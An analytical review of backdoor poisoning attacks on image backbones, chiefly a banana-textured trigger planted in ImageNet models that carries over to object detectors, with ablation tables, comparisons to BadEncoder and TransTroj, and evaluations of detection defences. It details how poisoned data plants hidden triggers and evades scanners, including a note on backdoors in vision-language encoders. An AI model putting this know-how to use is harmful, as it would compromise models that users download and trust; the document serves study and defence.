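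Both losses use features from a VGG-16, while the attacked backbones have other designs, mainly ResNet-50. The attacker can therefore make the trigger without access to the target model. Unlike the 2020 grocery patch, the trigger does not have to be adjusted against a particular classifier. Its VGG-16 features only have to resemble those of a banana.

That choice may favour texture more than the attack needs. VGG-16 was more texture-biased than ResNet-50 in tests by Geirhos and colleagues, so it probably responds to surface patterns that have less effect on ResNet-50. The results below show that the trigger also works on ResNet-50, but they can't show how much of the banana texture measured with VGG-16 would count as banana texture in another network.

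### Training on the trigger alone

Liu and colleagues remove the background, a method they call context-free learning. They put the trigger on a plain white image, whereas ordinary poisoning pastes it onto a photograph. They vary the trigger's size and position between images, because objects in detection datasets vary in the same way, and label each image with the target class. Because the image contains no other object, everything the network can learn from it comes from the trigger.

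This suits a task that labels objects. The kind of detector they attacked picks out candidate regions and classifies each one from the backbone's features there. A cartoon on a white background looks much like a photograph of a single object, so pre-training may lead the backbone to treat the trigger as a separate object. A classifier, by contrast, has to output "banana" for a photograph of a dog with the patch on it. It could do this by suppressing the evidence for "dog" across the whole picture, which would give a detector no reason to draw a box around the patch.

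The method also avoids plainly wrong labels, which would be evidence of tampering. A reviewer would see that a photograph of a dog labelled "banana" is mislabelled, but a banana-textured cartoon on a white background, though peculiar, contains no other object that the label should have named.

### A tenth of one per cent, or half the bananas

Liu and colleagues added 1,300 context-free images to the ImageNet training set and report a poisoning rate of 0.1%. That is correct for the whole set, which has 1,281,167 images in 1,000 classes according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. But all the added images have the same label, and each ImageNet class originally has between 732 and 1,300 images, so the added images make up at least half of the target class.

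| Images already in the target class | Context-free images added | Share of the class that shows the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300 (largest class) | 1,300 | 50% |
| 732 (smallest class) | 1,300 | 64% |

In a poisoned ImageNet, at least half of the images labelled "banana" would be the same cartoon on a white background. The network is therefore pre-trained on the trigger at least as often as on real bananas, which partly explains why classification success is so high.

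Because the cartoons are concentrated in the banana folder, anyone who opened it would notice the attack immediately. The attack is much harder to notice in the dataset as a whole. Someone sampling all the images at random would have to look at about a thousand to expect to find one cartoon. If the training images are as accurately labelled as the 1,500 test images in the manual check, ImageNet also already contains about 4,000 wrong labels, roughly three times as many as the attack adds. Most users download only the finished model, so only the people who maintain the dataset or train on it could catch the attack by looking in the folder.

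The trigger's high share of the class does not by itself make context-free poisoning better than ordinary poisoning. If an attacker pastes the trigger on 1,300 photographs and relabels them as bananas, the trigger appears in just as large a share of the class.

### More reference pictures, more detections

In their ablations, Liu and colleagues changed one part of the attack at a time. Every ablation used a ResNet-50 pre-trained on poisoned ImageNet and then reused for object detection on ImageNet. As in their main experiments, the user trains only the new component and leaves the backbone unchanged.

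One ablation varied the number of reference photographs, with zebra as the target class:

| Reference photographs | Attack success, classification | Attack success, detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 14.80% |
| 10 | 100% | 41.70% |
| 20 | 100% | 65.10% |
| 30 | 100% | 78.00% |
| 40 | 100% | 91.40% |
| 50 | 100% | 89.20% |
| 60 | 100% | 88.98% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 76.6% and 77.0%, compared with 77.7% for a model without a backdoor. Every version of the trigger worked perfectly on the classifier, including the one that almost failed on the detector. The trigger also worked on ordinary photographs, although it had appeared only on white backgrounds during training.

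The middle column shows that a classifier doesn't need a good texture match when the trigger appears in half of a class. It does not prove that texture is useless for classification, because a score of 100% leaves no room for improvement.

The gap between the columns probably arises because the user keeps the backbone but replaces the final layer with a new component. The original final layer can learn to predict "zebra" from two separate sets of features, those of real zebras and those that respond only to the trigger. The user trains the new component on clean pictures, in which the trigger never appears, so it learns to recognize real zebras from the backbone's features but doesn't learn to connect the trigger's own features with zebras. The backdoor therefore survives only if the trigger produces features that resemble those of a real zebra.

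A trigger that matches zebra texture may already activate some of the backbone's zebra features. Training can then teach the model to label the trigger as a zebra by strengthening those features instead of learning separate ones. This explanation is inferred from the results, but it can be tested by measuring features in the poisoned backbone. If it is right, the trigger's features should be close to those of real zebras when the trigger comes from 40 references and further away when it comes from five.

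Five photographs of zebras do surprisingly badly, given that all five presumably show stripes. The averaging in the style loss may explain this. The mean of five photographs depends heavily on their particular lighting, distance and background. If the photographs are chosen independently, the expected squared error of the mean is eight times smaller with 40. If so, the extra references help by bringing the trigger closer to what is typical of the class, rather than by adding texture. Colour and background would become more typical along with the stripes, so the ablation doesn't show which of them helps.

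Liu and colleagues suggest that the slight decline after 40 photographs occurs because the generator is too simple to learn from so many and because more photographs bring more noise. Neither explanation fits the formula well, since the generator has a single average to match however many references there are, and averaging usually reduces noise. The larger sets contained all the photographs in the smaller ones, so a few unusual zebras among the last twenty could explain the two-point drop. The very low figure for five may also depend partly on which five photographs came first.

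### Plain, coloured and textured versions

Liu and colleagues tested three versions of the trigger for both banana and strawberry: the plain content image, the same image in the colours of the target class, and the fully restyled image. In both cases, detection success rose as they added more of the target class's appearance, and they take this as confirmation that performance depends on texture.

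The comparison is clearer evidence for a role for texture than anything in the sunset experiments, where a purple tint was enough. Full restyling had more effect than colour alone, which should not have happened if only colour mattered. But style transfer also copies small pieces of contour and changes in local contrast, so the added effect can't be attributed to texture alone. Bananas and strawberries also have unusually characteristic colours, so although they show that colour helps, they are poor classes for estimating how much it helps in general.

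The ablations do not test a trigger with the texture of the wrong class, such as a strawberry-textured cartoon labelled "banana". It is therefore unclear whether matching the target class matters in detection, or whether any busy texture would work, as jaguar fur did for a dog breed in classification.

For the ResNet-50 experiments on ImageNet and COCO, another standard collection of photographs, the preprint's tables leave the clean model's baseline success rate blank. They include it for ViTAEv2-B, a transformer with about 100 million parameters. Without any poisoning, this model is listed as classifying 100% of the pictures with the trigger as "banana", but as detecting a banana in only 0.70%.

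The 100% figure may be a mistake, and the preprint includes no comment on it. Even the patch that Tao and colleagues found by searching for a weakness in VGG16 reached only 93.82%. If the figure is right, texture alone caused the misclassifications on this model and the backdoor contributed nothing. The 0.70% figure, by contrast, shows that banana texture was not enough to fool an ordinary detector. Poisoning raised that figure to 52.90%, so it accounted for nearly all of the attack's success there. Texture may help poisoning carry over to a new task, but on this evidence it does not replace poisoning.

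### The background matters more than expected

Liu and colleagues also put the same banana trigger on different backgrounds during poisoning:

| Background in the poisoned images | Attack success, detection |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 20.35% |
| Grey | 66.21% |
| Black | 70.21% |
| White | 88.20% |

With the same trigger and poisoning rate, replacing photographs with white raised the success rate by 68 percentage points, so a texture match alone is evidently not enough to explain why this attack works. The match does seem to help somewhat even with ordinary poisoning. At the same poisoning rate, the BadNets patch, which has no such match, reached only 0.01% in detection, 20 points below the banana-textured cartoon. That gap is only a rough guide to the effect of texture, because the two triggers also differ in other ways.

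A well-matched texture and a white background each seem to have little effect without the other. A well-matched trigger on photographs had a success rate of 20.35%, and a poorly matched trigger, made from five zebra photographs and placed on white, reached 14.80%. With both a good match and a white background, the rate was around 90%. The target classes differ, so these rates aren't directly comparable. The pattern would make sense if texture gives the trigger some of the target class's features and the blank background makes the network more likely to associate the label with those features.

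The preprint's account explains only part of the table. Grey and black images are as free of context as white ones, yet white did 22 points better than grey and 18 points better than black. Many of ImageNet's banana photographs may have a white background, which would make the trigger on white look more like a typical banana picture. If so, the ranking should change for zebras, which people rarely photograph in a studio. Contrast could also explain the difference, since the outline of a yellow cartoon may stand out differently against each shade. Under either explanation, a white background would itself be a kind of context.

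### Patch size

The trigger in the main experiments measures 80 by 80 pixels and covers about 3.5% of a detection image. Smaller triggers worked less well:

| Trigger size in pixels | Approximate share of the image | Attack success, detection |
|---|---|---|
| 40 × 40 | 0.9% | 42.10% |
| 60 × 60 | 2.0% | 67.34% |
| 80 × 80 | 3.5% | 88.20% |
| 100 × 100 | 5.5% | 89.84% |

These figures may have nothing to do with texture. Small objects are generally hard to detect, as *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* notes, and the average object in its localisation images fills 35.8% of the picture, ten times as much as the trigger. The right comparison would be with real bananas shrunk to 40 by 40 pixels. If the detector missed about half of those too, the small trigger would be failing for the same reason they do. A texture explanation would also predict some drop in detection, because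 a small patch has room for fewer repetitions of a pattern, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart from size alone.

Liu and colleagues chose their standard trigger size and number of references because those settings did well in these same tests. The 88.20% for the standard attack on bananas is therefore closer to the best the attack can do than to what an attacker would get on a first attempt.

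### Why too much texture makes the trigger fail

If texture were simply what carries the backdoor across tasks, giving it more weight should help, or at least do no harm. Liu and colleagues tried three values of α:

| Weight of style (α) | Attack success, detection |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 34.62% |
| 100,000 | 88.42% |
| 1,000,000 | 23.91% |

The strongest style did worse than the weakest. Liu and colleagues speculate that too much style makes the trigger so similar to the target class that a backdoor becomes hard to embed.

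This explanation can hold if the classifier takes banana texture for a banana and the detector does not. Otherwise, a trigger that closely resembled a banana should make the detector report a banana even without a backdoor. Training changes a network only to the extent that its answers are wrong. If the classifier already labels a patch of banana texture as "banana", its loss on the poisoned images is close to zero and pre-training barely alters the backbone. The detector then inherits no backdoor, and the texture alone does not fool it. The clean ViTAEv2-B, with its 100% in classification and 0.70% in detection, would be an example.

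However, the poisoned version of that model is evidence against the explanation. Poisoning raised detection success by 52 points, but it should have had almost no effect if the clean classifier really output "banana" every time, because there was little left to learn from the trigger. Either the 100% figure is wrong, or a trigger can closely resemble its target class to a classifier and still be used to implant a backdoor.

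A simpler explanation is that too much style destroys the cartoon. As α grows, the content loss has less weight and pattern replaces the cartoon's outline. The resulting square of banana texture may not look enough like an object for a detector to draw a box around it. If so, the trigger needs a recognisable shape as well as a matching texture, which fits Burgert and colleagues' finding that convolutional networks depend heavily on the contours of an object's parts.

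The choice of content image made little difference, with success above 79% for all four pictures (Hello Kitty, Pikachu, Doraemon and a flower). All four have clear outlines, so this result is not evidence against a need for form. A featureless square would have been more informative, because it would have had texture and no form from the start.

Testing the three triggers on unpoisoned classifiers would help decide between the explanations. If excessive similarity is the problem, the trigger with the strongest style should make these classifiers predict "banana" far more often than the other two do. If the loss of form is the problem, there is no reason to expect this difference, and restoring the cartoon's outline over the strong texture should raise detection success again.

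## Whether the textured trigger works after a change of task

Liu and colleagues tested the Pre-trained Trojan attack on several downstream tasks and reported success rates from about 10% to 99%. The highest rates come from tests where the user left the backbone unchanged, and all of them are for the kind of error that is easiest to cause in a detector.

### What counts as a success

In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) describe four effects an attacker might want a trigger to have on a backdoored detector: creating a false object, changing the label of a nearby object, changing the labels of all objects in the picture, or making an object disappear. They poisoned the training data of two detectors directly, with a small chessboard pattern as the trigger and "person" as the target class, then trained the detectors further on clean pictures from another dataset.

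| Attacker's goal | Poisoning rate | Success after poisoning | Success after further clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a false object | 10% | 95.4–98.3% | 92.1–93.8% |
| Relabel a nearby object | 30% | 59.4–88.2% | 17.6–18.1% |
| Relabel every object | 30% | 47.4–75.7% | 13.9–14.5% |
| Make an object disappear | 20% | 55.3–80.0% | 50.9–63.0% |

The detector's box counts as a false object if it has the target label, a confidence above 0.5 and an overlap above 0.5 with the intended box. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the intended box is 80 pixels square and the detector draws a 100-pixel square around it, the overlap is 6,400/10,000 = 0.64, which is high enough. If the detector draws a 120-pixel square instead, the overlap is 0.44, which is too low.

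Creating a false object was the easiest goal even though it had the lowest poisoning rate. Chan and colleagues explain that the detector only has to retain its response to the trigger, whatever else is in the picture. Relabelling an object means overriding the object's own features, which can change with the dataset. After the clean training, the trigger still made the detector label 38% of cars as people, but only 5% of televisions, a class that also included monitors and laptops in the new dataset.

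Liu and colleagues tested the attack only for creating false objects. They argue that hiding or relabelling real objects would need the same procedure with a different loss function. This holds for an attacker who poisons the detector's own training data, as Chan and colleagues did. But the Pre-trained Trojan attacker has no influence over the detector's loss and can only supply labelled images to a classifier. Training on a picture of the trigger on a white background, labelled "banana", does not train the network to overlook a pedestrian. The results below are therefore poor evidence that the attack could hide or relabel real objects.

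The false detections of people survived the clean training almost intact, even though the chessboard trigger looks nothing like a person. Chan and colleagues also tried pictures of a watermelon, the sun and a Poké Ball as triggers, with almost the same results. A backdoor planted in a detector can evidently survive a change of dataset even if the trigger's texture doesn't match the target class. A match might still help when the task changes, because the attacker then never trains the part of the model that predicts the bounding boxes.

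### From classification to detection and segmentation

For their main test, Liu and colleagues pre-trained a ResNet-50 on poisoned ImageNet, froze it and attached a common detector, Faster R-CNN. They trained the new parts on a tenth of the available detection images, all clean. They did the same with seven older attacks. The table shows a selection of the results, averaged over five runs.

| Attack | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Success, classification | Success, detection |
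|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | 0.1% | 81.75% | 0.01% |
| BadNets | Patch | 10% | 99.99% | 0.03% |
| Blended | Faint picture over the whole image | 0.1% | 99.43% | 0.03% |
| Blended | Faint picture over the whole image | 10% | 99.99% | 9.37% |
| SIG | Faint wave pattern over the whole image | 0.1% | 99.83% | 1.32% |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the whole image | 10% | 96.44% | 0.00% |
| Pre-trained Trojan | Banana-textured patch | 0.1% | 100% | 88.20% |

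The attack hardly affected ordinary detection. Mean average precision was 53.72%, compared with 54.76% for a detector built on a clean backbone.

Some of these comparisons are unfair to the older attacks, because an attack succeeds only if the detector draws a box around the trigger, and a trigger that covers the whole image has no specific location to box. The BadNets patch is the best comparison because it has a location and is the same size as the textured patch. It almost never worked on the detector, and using a hundred times as many poisoned images made no real difference. However, the ablations showed that much of the textured patch's lead over BadNets comes from the white background used during poisoning.

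Liu and colleagues then trained detectors on COCO, so that both the task and the dataset changed. They also tested instance segmentation.

| Target class | Success, detection | Success, segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 99.00% | 99.60% |
| Umbrella | 93.80% | 90.90% |
| Orange | 87.50% | 91.40% |
| Zebra | 86.64% | 88.90% |

None of the older attacks exceeded 6.90% in detection or 3.35% in segmentation. The poisoned backbones did not measurably reduce detection performance, but they lowered the mean average precision of segmentation from 52.81% to about 51%.

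The ranking of the classes does not fit the texture explanation well. Burgert and colleagues found that zebra is one of the few classes ResNet-50 still recognises well when local shape is removed, so a texture trigger should work well with zebra as the target. But zebra ranked last in both tasks, while umbrella, which has no characteristic texture, ranked second in detection. The order isn't stable, since zebra did slightly better than banana on ImageNet detection (91.40% in the ablation against 88.20%). Detectors also differ in how readily they report each class, which could hide an effect of texture. Even so, the success rate does not seem to depend much on how distinctive the target's texture is.

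The high segmentation numbers add less independent evidence than they seem to, because the segmentation model, Mask R-CNN, extends Faster R-CNN and finds and classifies boxes in much the same way before it marks each object's pixels. A trigger that produces a false box in one model is likely to do so in the other. A task without boxes, such as estimating depth or describing a picture in words, would have been a harder test, but Liu and colleagues leave further tasks to future work.

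### How the backdoor reaches a new predictor

The ablations suggested that the backdoor survives only if the trigger produces features like those of the target class, because the user trains a new predictor on clean pictures. A toy example with invented numbers illustrates this using two kinds of feature, one that real bananas activate and one that only the trigger activates.

Suppose the poisoned classifier gives the banana features and the trigger's own features a weight of 8 each when it computes its score for "banana". The new predictor also learns a weight of 8 for the banana features, because its training pictures include real bananas. Those pictures never include the trigger, and training changes a weight only when its feature is active, so the weight for the trigger's own features stays close to its small starting value, rounded here to 0.

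| Input | Banana features | Trigger-only features | Old classifier's score | New predictor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real banana | 1.0 | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Poorly matched trigger | 0.1 | 1.0 | 8.8 | 0.8 |
| Well-matched trigger | 0.9 | 0.3 | 9.6 | 7.2 |

Both triggers fool the old classifier, but the new predictor gives a high score only to the well-matched one, whose features it treats as those of a banana. The main results follow the same pattern, with nearly every attack succeeding in classification but only the textured patch succeeding often in detection. A frozen backbone helps the attacker because it keeps the features fixed. If the user also trains the backbone, the features can change, and in the tests of defences this removed most of the attack's effect.

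Liu and colleagues did not publish measurements of the trigger's features in the poisoned ResNet-50, so this mechanism remains an inference there. An earlier attack designed around the features provides more direct evidence.

### Encoders trained without labels

Many backbones now come from self-supervised learning, which uses no labels, so an attacker cannot poison them by adding a trigger to pictures and labelling those pictures "banana". SimCLR, one such method, makes two randomly altered copies of each picture and trains a network, called an encoder, to give the two copies similar features and other pictures different ones.

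Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, get around this by training the features directly. Their attacker starts with a clean encoder f and produces a backdoored one, f′, by increasing three similarities at once:

- between f′(picture with the trigger) and f′(reference picture of the target class)
- between f′(reference picture) and f(reference picture)
- between f′(ordinary picture) and f(ordinary picture)

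Increasing the first similarity plants the backdoor, and increasing the other two preserves how the encoder represents the target class and everything else. A classifier trained on these features will probably give the trigger the same label as the reference picture. Jia and colleagues confirmed that the backdoored encoder gives the trigger and the reference picture much more similar features than the clean encoder does.

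The reported results include the clean-model baseline. The tests used an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and a white square in the corner of the image as the trigger.

| New classification task | Success with clean encoder | Success with backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 2.79% | 98.64% |
| House numbers | 37.53% | 99.14% |
| Everyday objects (STL10) | 10.38% | 99.73% |

The 10.38% success rate on STL10 is about what a trigger with no effect would achieve, because one in ten pictures there already belongs to the target class. Jia and colleagues attribute the 37.53% on the house-number set to the choice of target, the digit one, which is the most common digit in that set. A white square has practically no texture, so a backdoor can carry over to a new classification task without a textured trigger.

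The textured trigger did not carry over to detection. Liu and colleagues also adapted their attack to a SimCLR encoder released by Google and compared this version with BadEncoder. They used a similar loss to bring their banana trigger, on a white background, closer to 40 banana photographs. In this version the attacker controls the encoder's training, whereas in the main version the attacker only adds data.

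| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Success, classification | Detection mAP | Success, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 67.76% | not given | 46.63% | not given |
| BadEncoder | 62.95% | 73.71% | 48.80% | 0.40% |
| Pre-trained Trojan | 65.76% | 98.38% | 51.23% | 37.60% |

BadEncoder trains on photographs with the trigger pasted on, so the encoder may learn to change the features of the whole picture. That is enough to fool a classifier, but a detector needs banana-like features in the region around the trigger. The comparison doesn't show whether texture or the blank background caused the difference in results, because the two attacks differ in both.

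The 37.60% rate is also less than half the rate for the labelled ResNet-50. Liu and colleagues expected this version to be harder because the link to the target class is only implicit. Both backdoored encoders made better detectors than the clean one, by up to 4.6 points. There is no obvious reason for this improvement, since the loss keeps their features close to the clean encoder's. The experimental set-up may explain differences of a few points in these results, but it would not explain the much larger gap between 0.40% and 37.60%.

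### Larger backbones and driving scenes

Liu and colleagues tested the fine-tuning version of the attack on two vision transformers, ViTAEv2-B and ViTAEv2-H. ViTAEv2-H has about 600 million parameters, six times as many as ViTAEv2-B. Based on the percentages they report, the fine-tuning set held around 1,300 images, about 250 of which showed the trigger. They then tested detection on COCO.

They also tried 3D object detection, in which a model estimates where cars are in space from a single camera picture. They poisoned ImageNet with "car" as the target, and trained two 3D detectors, SMOKE and ImVoxelNet, on KITTI, a dataset of recorded driving scenes.

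| Downstream model | Precision, clean | Precision, poisoned | Success, clean | Success, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO detector on ViTAEv2-B | 54.60% | 50.10% | 0.70% | 52.90% |
| COCO detector on ViTAEv2-H | not given | 52.70% | not given | 55.60% |
| SMOKE | 15.56% | 12.93% | 0.00% | 11.86% |
| ImVoxelNet | 24.10% | 19.10% | 0.00% | 10.40% |

For the 3D detectors, precision refers to the easiest of KITTI's three levels of difficulty.

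The attack on transformers succeeded on about half of the pictures, and this time the poisoned models were noticeably less accurate. ViTAEv2-B's classification accuracy fell from 84.71% to 80.76%. The poisoned ViTAEv2-H reached only 78.18%, a loss of at least 6.5 points if its clean version was at least as accurate as the smaller, clean ViTAEv2-B. A user who compared a downloaded model with its published accuracy would notice losses of this size. The fine-tuning procedure may have caused them rather than the trigger, since adding poisoned images to the full training set lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by less than one point.

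Driving scenes produced the weakest results. Both 3D detectors were poor at finding real cars even before the attack, and Liu and colleagues take this into account when judging the success rates. Umbrellas, like cars, have little characteristic texture, but they did well on COCO, so a lack of texture does not explain the low rate for cars. The poisoned ImVoxelNet lost about a fifth of its precision on real cars, a considerable side effect for a trigger that worked about one time in ten.

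Liu and colleagues suggest, and illustrate with pictures, that an attacker could stick the trigger on walls or road signs. But their experiment uses existing recordings from KITTI, so it does not test a printed patch under real light and at real distances. According to *BadDet+* (2026), a newer study of backdoors in detectors, Doan and colleagues found in 2024 that attacks with synthetic triggers generalise poorly to physical objects such as traffic signs. The patch is also plainly visible, although people may not recognise a cartoon with banana texture as a threat.

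### What the missing baseline could change

The main ResNet-50 results have no clean-model baseline, so they don't show directly how many false bananas the patch would produce in an unpoisoned detector, but one ablation gives an indirect limit. When Liu and colleagues used the same banana trigger on ordinary photographs during poisoning, the detector reported a false banana only 20.35% of the time. Unless this poisoning made the detector less responsive to the trigger, the rate for a clean detector can't be much higher. On that assumption, poisoning added at least 68 of the 88 points on ImageNet.

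The detection baselines that Liu and colleagues do report are all 0.70% or lower, which also suggests that the attack's success in detection is a real backdoor effect. The exact size of that effect on ResNet-50 is unknown.

The classification results are harder to interpret because the trigger's listed success rate on the clean ViTAEv2-B is 100%. The figure may be a misprint, or it could come from a test on blank backgrounds, where the trigger is the only object and "banana" is a reasonable guess, although the preprint describes placing triggers on test images. If the figure is correct for ordinary photographs, the 100% scores for poisoned classifiers elsewhere in the study are not evidence of a backdoor either, until someone tests the same triggers on clean versions of those models.

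Even if the clean classifier's perfect score is correct, poisoning could still change the backbone. The score counts only the top answer, and with 1,000 classes "banana" can come first with a confidence of 30%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that confidence, so it is 1.20 at 30% confidence and 0.01 at 99%. A network that always ranks "banana" first, but with low confidence, can therefore still learn a good deal from the poisoned images. This would reconcile the clean classifier's perfect score with the rise from 0.70% to 52.90% in detection.

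Running the clean model on photographs with and without the patch would easily settle the question. Liu and colleagues released their code with the 2025 journal version, but no one appears to have independently replicated the attack, so all the cross-task rates for the textured trigger come from the group that designed it.

### Matching features without texture

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, pursue the same resemblance between trigger and target class by another route. They argue that users' training erases most encoder backdoors because the trigger never appears in clean data. If the trigger has the same features as the target class, real pictures of that class should keep the backdoor alive. Their attack, TransTroj, starts by computing a faint pattern t to add to every picture x:

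choose t to maximise the average similarity between F(x + t) and r

F is the clean encoder, and r is the average of its features over ten reference photographs of the target class. No pixel may change by more than 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. The attacker then trains the encoder to increase the similarity further while keeping the features of ordinary pictures the same.

Averaging over several references matters here, as it did for the zebra textures. With a single photograph of a dog as the reference, the attack sometimes failed. One photograph gave a success rate of only 6.43%, and Wang and colleagues found that the user's classifier did not recognise it as a dog. A trigger can only produce the label that the new classifier gives to its reference. Jia and colleagues had a similar result with three pictures of trucks, which gave success rates of 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23% when used alone and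 99.24% when used together.

Wang and colleagues let the user train the whole model, encoder included, for 20 passes over the new data. Across three encoders and six classification tasks, TransTroj succeeded on 91.47% to 100% of pictures. BadEncoder stayed below 10% in 13 of the 18 combinations, so its high rates with a frozen encoder mostly did not survive. To see how much the computed pattern contributed, they replaced it with other triggers and kept the rest of the attack the same, with "sunflower" as the target:

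| Trigger | CIFAR-100 | Caltech 101 | Caltech 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 68.84% | 10.94% | 6.29% |
| Wave pattern | 1.43% | 90.61% | 74.69% |
| Random noise | 1.54% | 19.64% | 0.84% |
| Pattern matched to the target's features | 100% | 98.68% | 98.79% |

Only the matched pattern worked on all three tasks. The wave pattern did surprisingly well on two of them, so a trigger with no planned resemblance can sometimes survive a change of task, but an attacker could not rely on this. The random noise was at most half as strong as the matched pattern, so comparing the two is a little unfair.

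In TransTroj, the attacker fits the pattern to the clean encoder before planting the backdoor, so the pattern is a positive trigger in Huang and colleagues' sense and, like theirs, may often succeed without any backdoor. Wang and colleagues report success rates only for backdoored encoders, so their results don't show how much the backdoor adds.

These results suggest that texture is one way to obtain the right features, and perhaps not the most effective. But it is more practical for an attacker who can only add images to a dataset, because computing a pattern like TransTroj's requires the encoder's weights, whereas Liu and colleagues made their textures with an unrelated VGG-16. A textured patch could in principle also be printed, while a faint change to every pixel requires access to the digital image. TransTroj was tested only on classification tasks, so the results do not show that its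 pattern could make a detector draw a box.

Both attacks work only if the target class exists in the new task. Banana, umbrella, orange and zebra are among both ImageNet's 1,000 classes and COCO's 80. Strawberry, which Liu and colleagues used in an ablation, is not in COCO, so a COCO detector could not output that label however well the trigger matched. It might label the trigger as an apple or detect nothing. An attacker who poisons a general-purpose backbone must guess which classes its users will keep, and common objects are the safest guess. Sunflower, leopard and kangaroo appear in three of Wang and colleagues' datasets, and for each class, attacks using a single backdoored encoder succeeded at least 97% of the time on all three datasets.

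Researchers have since extended encoder backdoors to models that produce text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) plants them in encoders used by large vision-language models. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) found in *Poison-then-Hide* that earlier encoder backdoors often fail when the user trains the whole model. They presented a backdoor that succeeds up to 97% of the time if the attacker can anticipate the user's task.

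## Defences tested against textured triggers

In their 2023 preprint, Liu and colleagues tested four defences against the Pre-trained Trojan attack. Neural Cleanse and AEVA check a trained classifier for signs of a backdoor, TeCo checks each image for a trigger, and fine-tuning is meant to remove the backdoor. All four tests used a ResNet-50 with "banana" as the target class. There was already some reason to expect textured triggers to be difficult, since scanners had missed the final version of the sunset backdoor and people had mostly failed to identify fur and skin styles.

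| Defence | Measure | Clean model | BadNets | Pre-trained Trojan | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Anomaly index | 1.638 | 2.152 | 1.927 | 2 |
| AEVA | Anomaly index | −0.651 | 4.568 | −0.653 | 4 |
| TeCo | AUROC | not applicable | 0.93 | 0.76 | none |

### Searching a classifier for its trigger

Neural Cleanse relies on a backdoor being a shortcut. To make a clean classifier call every picture a banana, one should have to change many pixels, whereas a small patch is enough if the classifier has a backdoor. For each class, the method searches for the smallest patch that sends all pictures to that class. It then checks whether one class needs an unusually small patch:

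anomaly index = |patch size − median size| / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

The median absolute deviation is the typical distance of the sizes from their median. If the median is 100 pixels and the deviation is 20, a class that needs only 30 pixels scores 70/29.7 = 2.4, which is suspicious. A class that needs 45 pixels scores 1.9 and passes.

Neural Cleanse missed the textured backdoor by only 0.073 and caught BadNets by only 0.152. A threshold of 1.8 would have caught both backdoors and cleared the clean model. There is only one score for each kind of model, so the difference between the two attacks could be due to chance. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) report two experiments with what appear to be the same settings, in which a patch backdoor scored 5.09 and 3.84, and a blended one 4.76 and 2.34. If scores on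 ImageNet vary even a tenth as much, a second textured model could easily have been caught.

BadNets is usually much easier to catch. Zhang and colleagues measured scores of 7.77 on CIFAR-10 and 4.83 on traffic signs, so Neural Cleanse seems to have had trouble with ImageNet whatever the trigger. Natural backdoors could be one reason. If small patches can already make a clean network predict many of its classes, a planted patch stands out less. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Neural Cleanse caught 75% of patch backdoors in models trained on 20 ImageNet classes, so it sometimes misses plain patches too.

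AEVA (Adversarial Extreme Value Analysis) uses only the classifier's answers to repeated random queries to estimate which pixel changes push pictures towards each class. In a backdoored model, the changes that lead to the target class should be concentrated in a few pixels, producing a sharp peak, so AEVA checks for a class with an unusually high peak. The textured model and the clean one had almost identical scores for "banana", so no threshold could have separated them. AEVA failed more clearly than Neural Cleanse, though this result also comes from a single model.

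Neither result shows that texture hid the backdoor, because the Pre-trained Trojan also differs from BadNets in its training images, which show the trigger on a blank background at varying sizes and positions. A trigger that works anywhere in the picture may not produce a sharp peak. Researchers could test whether texture matters by planting a backdoor the same way with the plain cartoon, without the banana texture. If AEVA also missed that backdoor, texture would probably not be the reason it missed the original.

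### Checking each image for a trigger

TeCo (Test-time Corruption Robustness Consistency Evaluation) applies blur, noise and other corruptions to an image, making each one stronger until the predicted label changes. For an ordinary image, the label tends to change at similar strengths across corruptions, perhaps at levels 3, 3, 4 and 3. If the label depends on a trigger, the levels might be 1, 5, 5 and 2, because some corruptions destroy the trigger and others leave it intact. TeCo treats an image as suspicious if these levels vary widely.

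Liu and colleagues tested TeCo on 1,300 clean images and 1,300 with a trigger. Its AUROC was 0.76, meaning that a randomly chosen image with the trigger looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 76% of the time. That is better than guessing, which would give 0.5, but not good enough to detect triggers reliably. TeCo's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.70, compared with 0.67 for flagging every image.

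The F1 score of 0.99 for BadNets is inconsistent with its AUROC of 0.93. With equal numbers of clean and triggered images, an F1 score that high requires an AUROC of at least about 0.97. One of the figures must be wrong or come from a different calculation, so the true gap between the attacks is uncertain.

Texture could plausibly matter here, because if the patch activates the features of real bananas, corruption should weaken it much as it weakens an ordinary object. The same would be true of a patch that a clean classifier already labels "banana", so a low TeCo score does not necessarily mean that a planted backdoor is well hidden. Running TeCo on a clean model with the same patch would help separate the two cases. TeCo also works only on classifiers, so it could not protect the object detectors the attack targets.

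### Fine-tuning the backbone

The attack had high success rates in detection when users left the backbone frozen. To test fine-tuning as a defence, Liu and colleagues also trained part of the backbone on clean detection images. ResNet-50 has five stages, and they trained the last one, two or three, each at two learning rates. After six passes over the data, the attack's success rate fell from 88.20% to between 10% and 20%, and performance on clean images improved.

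This is the most effective of the four defences, and it helps even users who don't suspect a backdoor. It did not remove the backdoor completely, because the false object still appeared more often than with clean detectors, which produced it in fewer than 1% of pictures. The preprint's ethical statement says that fine-tuning the whole backbone removes the poison, but all the reported runs kept the first two stages frozen.

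Liu and colleagues froze those stages because they mainly capture low-level features, which users often keep when they adapt a model. They also argue that the trigger works across tasks because tasks share low-level features such as texture. Sharing those features cannot be enough, because the backdoor did not survive even though they were unchanged. The link between banana texture and the label "banana" must therefore depend heavily on the later stages.

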